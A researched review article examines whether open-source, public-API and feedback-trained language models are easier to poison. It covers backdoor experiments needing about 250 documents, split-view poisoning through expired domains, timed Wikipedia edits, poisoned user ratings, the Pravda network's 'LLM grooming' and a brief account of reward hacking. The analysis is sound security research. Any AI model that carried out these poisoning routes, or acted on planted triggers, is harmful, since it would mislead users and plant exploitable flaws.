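# Data poisoning of AI models trained on open inputs and user feedback: open-source projects, public APIs and RLHF

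## How outside input enters training, and why that is thought to raise risk

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces its first demonstration in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers put digital stickers on stop signs in an image classifier's training pictures to teach it to misread signs that carried one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem on a larger scale because their developers gather data from many people, including people who write web pages, programmers who publish code, volunteers who build datasets and users who rate answers. An open input is a source of training data that people outside the developer's control can add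 to.

*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in the list of risks maintained by the software-security nonprofit OWASP, rates the risk as particularly high when data comes from external sources. It is easy to infer from this that open-source projects, public APIs and models trained heavily on human feedback are easier to manipulate than models from a closed pipeline. That inference may be right, but it combines several separate claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them.

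The running example is an attacker who wants a chatbot to recommend insecure code, so that programmers who take its advice build software with a vulnerability the attacker knows about. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists code assistants that suggest insecure code among the possible results of poisoning.

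### The stages of training

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers in stages, which differ in what data they use and who wrote it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of where outsiders' text ends up.

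In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, and 6.89% from code on GitHub, a site where anyone can publish software. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied only 0.04%, yet earlier work on poisoning at this stage largely exploited established sources such as Wikipedia, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The attacker in the example would have many more places to plant flawed code, including tutorials, forum answers and whole repositories in which it looks like normal practice.

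Olmo 3 then went through a shorter round of training, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens. Other models had generated more than half of that text. Question-and-answer flashcards derived from Reddit made up 5.9% of the tokens, so a poisoned post could still have reached the model in paraphrase, though the poison might not have survived the rewriting.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to act as an assistant by having it imitate example answers to requests. The larger Olmo 3 Think model, a version trained to reason before it answers, learned from about 2.25 million examples. Just under 4% of these began with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, or from OpenAssistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote. DeepSeek R1, another company's model, then wrote new answers to those prompts. Outsiders therefore wrote the questions but not the answers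 that Olmo 3 learned to imitate, which gives an attacker much less control than contributing complete conversations would. Other projects do use human-written answers, and developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility of an attacker among these contractors, but notes that the practical feasibility of this route is less well studied.

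The next stage, preference tuning, uses preference data, which records which of two answers a person preferred or whether the person approved of a single answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers as people would, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the preference data without a separate reward model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers often collect preference data from ordinary users as well as paid annotators. An attacker can therefore contribute to the training data without publishing any code, by voting for the insecure answer whenever the chatbot offers one.

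Olmo 3 Think's preference training used no human votes. For each of 200,000 prompts, its developers took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from a far weaker one with 0.6 billion. About a fifth of the prompts came from WildChat and OpenAssistant, but nobody outside the project chose which answers were preferred. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded Olmo 3 Think for answers that passed automatic checks, such as tests of its code, or that another model judged to be good. Openness and reliance on user feedback need separate treatment, because this project is about as open as projects get and still did not depend on such feedback.

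After releasing a model, a provider may periodically train it further on what users type and how they rate the replies. Some providers also run a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train their own copy of the provider's model on data they upload. An attacker could easily upload insecure code there, but this would train only the attacker's own copy.

### Poisoning, backdoors and their neighbours

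Researchers use the word "poisoning" inconsistently. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies data and the victim trains on it using the victim's own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and gives the victim a tampered model. The two attacks require very different access, so an experiment on model poisoning is weak evidence about what someone who can only contribute data could do.

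A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. With a backdoor, the poisoned chatbot in the example would give sound advice to most people who asked for help and recommend insecure code only when a question mentioned, say, a particular software library, whereas without one it would recommend insecure code to everyone. Early triggers were odd strings of characters that no normal user would type. More recent ones include long templates, topics and even the language of the request, so *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers as a class of conditional patterns rather than single strings.

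A trigger helps the attacker hide the planted behaviour, because a tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal model. Experiments therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and clean performance, which is how well the model does on everything else. They also report the amount of poison, either as a number of examples (the poison count) or as a share of the training data (the poison rate).

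Three other problems produce symptoms similar to those of data poisoning. Prompt injection happens after training. An attacker hides an instruction in a document that the chatbot will process for somebody else, such as a software library's manual. Because the chatbot receives instructions and data through the same channel, it follows the hidden instruction and recommends the flawed code. The behaviour stops when the manual is removed. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the chatbot writes malicious code it would normally refuse to write. This doesn't affect other people's conversations. Reward hacking needs no attacker. It can happen when a developer rewards a model each time its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to write code that passes the tests without doing the job.

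Poisoning means deliberately changing a model through its training data, but it can overlap with other kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a poisoning attack whose trigger phrase acts as a universal jailbreak. A manipulative conversation that doesn't change the model at the time also becomes training data if the provider later trains on it.

### The pipelines to compare

Open-source projects publish their data and code along with the trained parameters, and often accept contributions, while open-weight projects may release only the parameters. Open-source projects also borrow heavily from one another. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose developers relied mostly on public datasets assembled by other groups. These included the Dolma 3 pools, from which the Allen Institute also drew Olmo 3's pretraining text.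 One poisoned page in a shared pool could reach several models whose developers had no contact with the attacker.

Public APIs, which let outside software use a provider's model, range from services that only answer questions to services that accept training data. Models trained heavily on human feedback are another setting, which overlaps with the others because openness doesn't determine how much feedback a model receives. A proprietary chatbot can collect millions of votes while an open project collects none.

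The baseline for comparison is a more closed pipeline, in which the developer chooses, buys or generates the data and outsiders cannot see or change it. Real proprietary models fit that description only in part. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, datasets from GitHub and the sharing platform Hugging Face, and pages that the company's own crawler collected. It also lists licensed and private datasets, synthetic text, and chats from users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow the use of their data. ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' policies, reproduces a passage about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, in which the company described paid workers who choose between answers and test for safety. Web data enters such pipelines almost as freely as it enters Olmo 3's, but they differ in who can inspect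 the result and who can reach the later stages of training.

### The argument in five premises

The case that openness makes a model easier to manipulate comes down to this:

1. Outsiders have write access: they can put an example, or a label on an example, into data that a model is trained on.
2. The amount that one attacker can supply is enough to matter.
3. Training turns it into lasting behaviour that other people meet.
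4. The developer's checks miss it.
5. On these four points, open and feedback-dependent pipelines do worse than closed ones.

An attack fails if any of the first four claims is false. The fifth is a comparison, which could be false even if the other four were true of every model. For example, if all developers trained on the same poisoned crawl, they would all have a problem, and openness would not be the cause.

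To support the premise about write access, a researcher has to show that a person with no special standing can get material into a given stage of a given pipeline. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible at the preference stage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) states that anyone can place poisoned content on the web, but that attacks on instruction and preference data assume access that arbitrary web users do not have. Hillel and colleagues argue that an ordinary user can reach the preference stage through prompts and votes. Each claim could be true, but for different providers.

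The number of poisoned documents an attack needs affects who could carry it out. Olmo 3's pretraining mix drew on 3.87 billion documents. If an attacker needed to control one in every thousand, that would mean nearly four million documents, which would take an organisation. If a few hundred were enough regardless of the collection's size, one patient person could manage it. Telling these cases apart requires experiments that vary the poison count and the poison rate separately, across models and datasets of different sizes.

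To have a lasting effect on other people, poisoning must meet two requirements. The planted behaviour must survive any later training, so the attack success rate should be measured at the end of the whole pipeline; a rate measured straight after the poisoned stage is weak evidence about the model that users get. The behaviour must also appear in a model that other people use, in reply to questions the attacker did not write. An attacker who trains a private copy through a fine-tuning API and gets insecure code from it has met neither requirement until somebody else relies on that copy.

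Experimenters have often not tested the premise about checks. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) objects that earlier poisoning studies mostly assume the poisoned samples go directly into the training set. Real pipelines first discard a great deal of data. Olmo 3's developers cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 9.7 billion before selecting by quality. Their filters removed spam, duplicates and garbled text, which would hinder an attacker who posted one page ten thousand times. But a single well-written page of bad advice might benefit from the process, because the developers repeated the highest-scoring web pages up to seven times. Graf and colleagues built HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted web content remains after crawling and curation. A full test of the premise would also include the checks on the finished model, run by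 people who do not know the trigger.

The comparison between open and closed pipelines needs the most evidence and has the least available. Ideally, researchers would mount the same attack, with the same effort, against one of each. They can rebuild Olmo 3's pipeline from its published parts and poison the copy, but they cannot do this with Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic has published only a few pages about its training data. Demonstrated attacks will therefore tend to accumulate against open models whether or not those models are more vulnerable, so a count of published attacks cannot show which kind of pipeline is easier to poison.

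## Who can add to the training data

Every pipeline described so far lets outsiders add to the training data, if only because its developer trains on web pages, but what they control varies. Someone who publishes a tutorial containing flawed code controls text, while someone who presses the thumbs-up button under a flawed answer controls only a label on text the model wrote. A volunteer who adds a question and its answer to a public dataset controls both text and label, and can specify exactly what a model should learn to reply. It also matters how easily one person can pose as many, how long the material waits before anyone trains on it, and whether the changed model reaches the public or only the person who changed it.

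| Channel | What the outsider controls | Identity check | Time until training | Who gets the changed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | Text, and any captions on the page | None beyond registering a site, or an account on one | Weeks until the next crawl, then months or years | Everyone |
| Public datasets | Text, often with labels | An account, sometimes a maintainer's approval | Until the next release, and until a developer downloads it | Everyone who uses a model trained on the dataset |
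| Paid annotators | Labels, and often rewritten answers | Recruitment and a contract | Usually unpublished | Everyone |
| User conversations | The user's messages and, indirectly, the replies | An account at most | Usually unpublished | Everyone |
| Explicit ratings | A label on a reply | An account at most | Usually unpublished | Everyone |
| Implicit signals | A label that the provider infers from behaviour | Usually an account | Hours in the fastest cases | Everyone |
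| Uploaded fine-tuning files | Text and labels | An account, usually with payment details | Soon after upload | The contributor, unless they share the copy |

Implicit feedback is easy to overlook. A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code is in effect giving it positive feedback, and the company behind the code editor Cursor has trained on such choices within hours. By contrast, an AI developer may not train on a web page until years after somebody wrote it.

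### Changing web data after somebody has checked it

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider with no inside knowledge could be sure of getting material into a particular dataset. The paper describes two methods that provide this certainty, unlike publishing a page and hoping that a crawler finds it. Both exploit a delay between when someone collects or checks the data and when someone else uses it.

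One way to poison a large image dataset is to buy expired domain names that hosted some of its images. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned images, but its maintainers published only the web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images. Anyone can buy a domain name after its owner stops paying for it, and then change what its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. They call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different things at the same address.

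Someone who buys a lapsed domain can change the pictures it hosts but not their captions in the dataset. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested whether changing the pictures alone was enough. The researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset), all from domains they could have bought for a total of $1,000. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases, and it made a safety filter classify a harmless picture as obscene in more than 90% of cases.

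Lapsed domains are of little use to an attacker unless people are still downloading the datasets. To check, the researchers bought several of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of a real attack by searching two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content. The only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

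The other method targets Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot can preserve vandalism that editors undo minutes later. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before the copy. From 18 months of editing history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that timed edits could have reached the snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. The estimates were higher for most of the other languages they examined, reaching 25.3%, partly because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and its timing is easier to predict.

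Dataset maintainers have since partly closed the first gap, split-view poisoning, by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so users can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Checking also discards harmless images, because changes such as resizing alter the hash too. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a developer who enforced the check would have discarded more than half of the surviving images to exclude a few poisoned ones.

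For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that it could include editors' corrections. They estimated that a one-day wait would let editors reverse 90% of the vandalism they eventually catch, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The Wikimedia researchers they contacted acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

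Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. It made up 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection, and a tiny fraction of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The ordinary web pages that dominate that mix are harder to protect than Wikipedia. As Carlini and colleagues point out, Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators to reverse a bad edit. An attacker can publish a page of insecure code and leave it there.

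### What the providers do with chats, ratings and API traffic

OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. In August 2026, its *How your data is used to improve model performance* covered both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and its *What if I want to keep my history on* says that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Opting out excludes only new conversations from training.

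Google may use saved chats to train its models while a user's Keep Activity setting is on, according to answers dated August 2026 that accompany its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. In March 2025, when the setting had a different name, Google said it was on by default for adults.

Anthropic later began using consumer chats for training. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to decide by October 8 of that year whether to allow this, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. The company presented this as a free choice, while *Opt-out required*, from the German technology outlet heise online, described a system in which users have to object. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy, whatever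 the user has chosen.

Data-sharing defaults and opt-outs matter a great deal for privacy, but they have little effect on poisoning because an attacker will always leave sharing on. They do affect how many honest users' conversations dilute the attacker's.

Rating a chatbot's answer can give the company the surrounding conversation as well. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. When Keep Activity is off, Google collects the feedback along with up to 24 hours of preceding chats. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The user therefore supplies the question as well as the rating, and may have steered the chatbot towards the answer.

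These policies state what the companies may do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. A company could use thumbs-down votes to find faults without ever turning them into preference data. None of the three policies gives a training timetable or specifies how much weight a vote carries. Experiments can show what poisoned votes would do if a provider trained on them, but the policies can't establish that an outsider's vote reaches a given model.

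Anthropic also separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, and Google stores reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account. This protects users' privacy, but it could make it harder to notice that one person submitted a thousand ratings, unless the company checks for such patterns before it removes the identifying information.

OpenAI does not train on API traffic by default, although customers can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the company's testing interface. Anthropic likewise excludes API traffic unless a customer joins a partner programme or reports material through the feedback buttons. Google uses content from the free tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed human reviewers to read and annotate unpaid traffic, and applied the stricter rules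 for paid use to all use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Under the same terms, Google used customers' fine-tuning files only for fine-tuning.

A public API is an open input only if the company trains on the traffic. If it does not, millions of people can send questions to the model without being able to add to its training data. The same company's free consumer app may still let anyone with an account add to that data.

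### What recorded attempts have achieved

Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer. A planted page can then appear in a reply even if no model was trained on it, and it stops appearing when the page disappears or the provider blocks the site. Reports of poisoning often confuse this with a change in the model. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web page that named its author the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. That is too fast for a new round of pretraining, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) credits online misinformation groups with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which almost certainly also came from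 search results. A Reddit community devoted to such efforts had 46,000 followers by August 2026, but a false search summary is not evidence that its members have altered a model.

The Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish huge amounts of pro-Kremlin material, is a more serious attempt. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network's operators might be trying to make chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. It called this tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Riddle Russia reports that Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, also documented the systematic insertion of links to the network's sites into Wikipedia articles.

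Early evidence that the Pravda network had succeeded came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their replies. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used the site to support the claim.

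Microsoft's Copilot produced almost all of the citations, mostly in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that there was little sign of successful grooming and that chatbots cite the network when a search finds nothing better, which they call a data void. The low rates are good news for ordinary users. However, data voids and grooming can both explain the citations, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. Counting links mainly measures what the search engine returned, so their test is better evidence about retrieval than about training.

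For DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl itself. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even the larger figure is only about 0.002% of the roughly two billion items in a single monthly crawl. Because the archive held so few of the site's articles in late 2024, the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested the following spring can have learned very little from the English-language site through Common Crawl, though the chatbots' developers may also have run their own crawlers.

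DFRLab could not test whether any model had absorbed the newer pages. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. It could still test older articles by giving the model an opening sentence and checking whether the model continued the article word for word. The model did so for a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article spread a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times.

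Near-verbatim recall of a long text, without a search, is strong evidence that Meta trained on it. It doesn't show that Meta got the text from Common Crawl, since other sites may have copied it. It also doesn't show that the model would present the story as true if asked about the laboratories, because a model can recite an article and still describe its claims as false. DFRLab regards the training data as already compromised and cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. But teaching a model an unusual response to a trigger is a different task from changing its account of a war that a vast number of other pages also describe.

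The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this to mean that a page can be in the archive without entering a model's training data. That is true in general, but the test could also have failed because a model can't always recite text it was trained on.

Chance also affects whose text enters the training data. Glassbridge, a network of sites that distribute Chinese state media, built its pages so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software does not run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Press releases on the same sites used plain text, and Llama reproduced one of them almost word for word, a release about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War.

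Other campaigners want models to work badly, and care less about what the models get wrong. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, offers links that site owners can hide in their pages to lead AI crawlers to an endless supply of faulty code. The code contains logic errors and other bugs, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). Of the recorded attempts, this comes closest to the attack in the running example, but a model that makes random mistakes is much less useful to a criminal than one that keeps recommending the same exploitable flaw. The web company Cloudflare offers a similar-looking service, but its purpose is to waste unauthorised crawlers' computing resources by luring them into a maze of realistic but irrelevant pages (Schneier, *AI Data Poisoning*).

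Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to make small changes to an image before posting it. The picture looks almost the same to people but becomes harder for an AI system to learn from. An artist who uses it has more control than somebody who buys a lapsed domain, because the artist acts before the crawler arrives and can also write the caption. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* cautions that commercial systems are hard to poison because developers filter and clean their data before training. Neither TechRadar nor Landymore reports a measured effect of Nightshade or Poison Fountain on a commercial model.

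### How outsiders and insiders reach closed pipelines

Meta let people download Llama 3.1's parameters but kept its training data private, so the RT article is evidence about a closed data pipeline. Meta removes duplicates, filters pages and scores their quality before training, but the article still got through. Outsiders could discover this only because Meta also released the base model, the version before training as an assistant. DFRLab explains that the later training of chatbots such as ChatGPT obscures what they have memorised. A fully proprietary model could have the same article in its training data without anyone outside the company being able to tell. Anthropic lists Common Crawl among its sources for Claude Opus 5, so at least one such model draws on the same archive.

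DFRLab expects smaller developers and open-weight projects to suffer more, because they rely more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them rigorously. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it. The audit covered only one model, from one of the world's largest technology companies.

Contractors can influence a closed training pipeline more directly than users can. Google employs human reviewers, some from outside firms, to judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and to suggest better ones. The company uses this feedback to improve its models. A reviewer can therefore supply both a label and the text of an answer, while a user's thumbs-up supplies only a label. But reviewers work under contract for employers who know their names, and they see only a subset of chats. A reviewer who wanted Gemini to recommend insecure code would need to receive enough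 suitable programming questions to make a difference.

Employees may have broader access still, since someone has to assemble the data and run the training. The only recent sign of hostile intent among them comes from Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage AI models. Landymore, citing the technology news site *The Register*, relays an anonymous source's claim that its members work for major American AI companies. But the campaign works through public web pages, which anyone can publish, and Landymore reports no evidence that the members tampered with their employers' data.

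## How many poisoned examples are needed, and whether the effect lasts

An outsider who can get material into a training set must still supply enough of it to change the model. Researchers used to state that amount as a share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of a model's pretraining text. They considered this realistic because timed edits to Wikipedia alone could have reached 0.27% of the text behind the original OLMo model. The same calculation gives less than 0.003% for the later Olmo 3, which takes far less of its text from Wikipedia.

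As datasets grow, poisoning gets harder if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, but easier if it needs a fixed number of documents, because developers take text from more places where an attacker could plant poisoned documents. Both outcomes are plausible, because extra clean text should dilute the poison, but developers also train larger models on more text, and larger models learn more from each example.

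### The number of documents and their share

To separate the two possibilities, Alexandra Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing power. This ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount three times with 100 poisoned documents, three times with 250 and three times with 500.

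The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

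The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. These documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035% of the smallest models' training data, but only 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the largest models trained on. If the attack had needed 0.0035% of the data at every model size, poisoning a 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

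In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data directly. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. When they raised the share from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, the attack needed more examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the set of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. The researchers suspect that the model must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times. This would rarely be a problem for an outside attacker, whose pages would be scattered through the dataset.

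Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained a Meta chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made almost no difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, by then an old model. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

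For the GPT-3.5-Turbo runs they fitted a formula:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

In the formula, n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. With no poison the exponent is 1, so the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth and moves the success rate towards 100%. The size of the dataset has much less influence. The formula implies that if the dataset grew a hundredfold, from 1,000 examples to 100,000, an attacker would need only about a sixth more poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would also fit their results, so this one is a poor guide to datasets much larger than those they tested. In their pretraining runs, they found no dependence on dataset size.

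The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" in the sense that it barely changes as clean data is added. It can still differ greatly from one behaviour or training method to another, so 250 is not a universal number. The same GPT-3.5-Turbo backdoor needed 20 to 90 examples depending on the learning rate, which sets how far the model's parameters move at each update. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples were enough to push attack success above 90% in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. In *SilentCall* (2026), no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

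One patient person could publish 250 web pages, but that may not be enough to make a chatbot recommend insecure code. To produce gibberish, a model only has to associate a particular string with noise. To recommend insecure code, it would have to write code that works, looks normal and contains the right flaw, in answer to questions that the attacker never saw. Souly and colleagues did not test anything this complex, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples.

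The attacker would also have to get 250 documents through the developer's filters, which usually means publishing more than 250. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is almost 23 times the size of the largest dataset in these experiments, so 420,000 tokens would make up only about 0.000007% of it. The trend gives good reason to expect that dilution would not protect a model trained on that much data, but this is an extrapolation. The increase from the largest dataset tested to Olmo 3's mix is proportionally about as big as the increase from the smallest model's standard dataset to the largest model's.

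### Why more clean data may not help

Part of the explanation may be that neural networks can learn to detect a trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) studied a classifier with a single artificial neuron, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. The attacker adds a trigger signal to a share π of one class's training examples and mislabels them. If the neuron can only reweight its existing inputs, the signal strength the attacker needs is proportional to π^(−1/2), so the trigger must be ten times as strong if the share of poisoned examples falls a hundredfold. If the neuron can also learn a new feature that responds to the trigger, the strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/4), and the same fall requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

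Modern networks learn features, and small image classifiers behaved as the theory predicts. A weaker trigger was enough for those that learned features, at every share of poisoned data. This helps explain why an attacker loses so little when the share shrinks. It doesn't explain why a fixed number of documents should be enough, because the calculation assumes unlimited data and so doesn't include the number of poisoned examples.

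Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, named this effect after the pseudoscience that claims diluting a remedy makes it stronger. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research on subliminal learning had shown that a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. But a fresh copy of the model trained on the 5,000 lists never answered in German.

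The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The copy trained on this mixture answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and everyone else's in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time, so too little poison in the original set does not explain it either.

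The effect did not require subliminal learning either. In another experiment, the poison was 600 answers, again addressed to Michael, with bird names that had gone out of use since 1838. When trained on these alone, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of its replies to him. When the researchers added 20,000 answers addressed to other people, with bird names still in use, the share rose to 71.9%.

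Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data removes an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a series of numbers, so either could be the cue for German. The model mostly links German to the task, which is more prominent, and the effect stays hidden because nobody asks for number lists in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the likely cause.

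They express this as a simple regression, in which the share of the trait that the model picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmit about 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

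The formula also implies a minimum amount of poison. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so with the same constants, 250 poisoned examples would never transmit more than 14% of the trait. The experiments agree with the formula's general predictions. Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists, and it did not learn the backdoor at all when general instructions replaced the clean number lists.

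Dilution weakened the effect once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average. The backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues worked in their 13-billion-parameter models even though the poison was far sparser than that, probably because their documents showed the planted behaviour openly, whereas lists of numbers reflect it only indirectly.

An experiment with an image classifier makes the distinction clearer. The researchers added a white patch to pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then misread patched pictures of those digits almost every time, with or without extra clean data. But adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 helped the backdoor spread to 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the researchers had not poisoned. The share of patched pictures of these digits misread as 7 rose from 9.8% to 60.5%.

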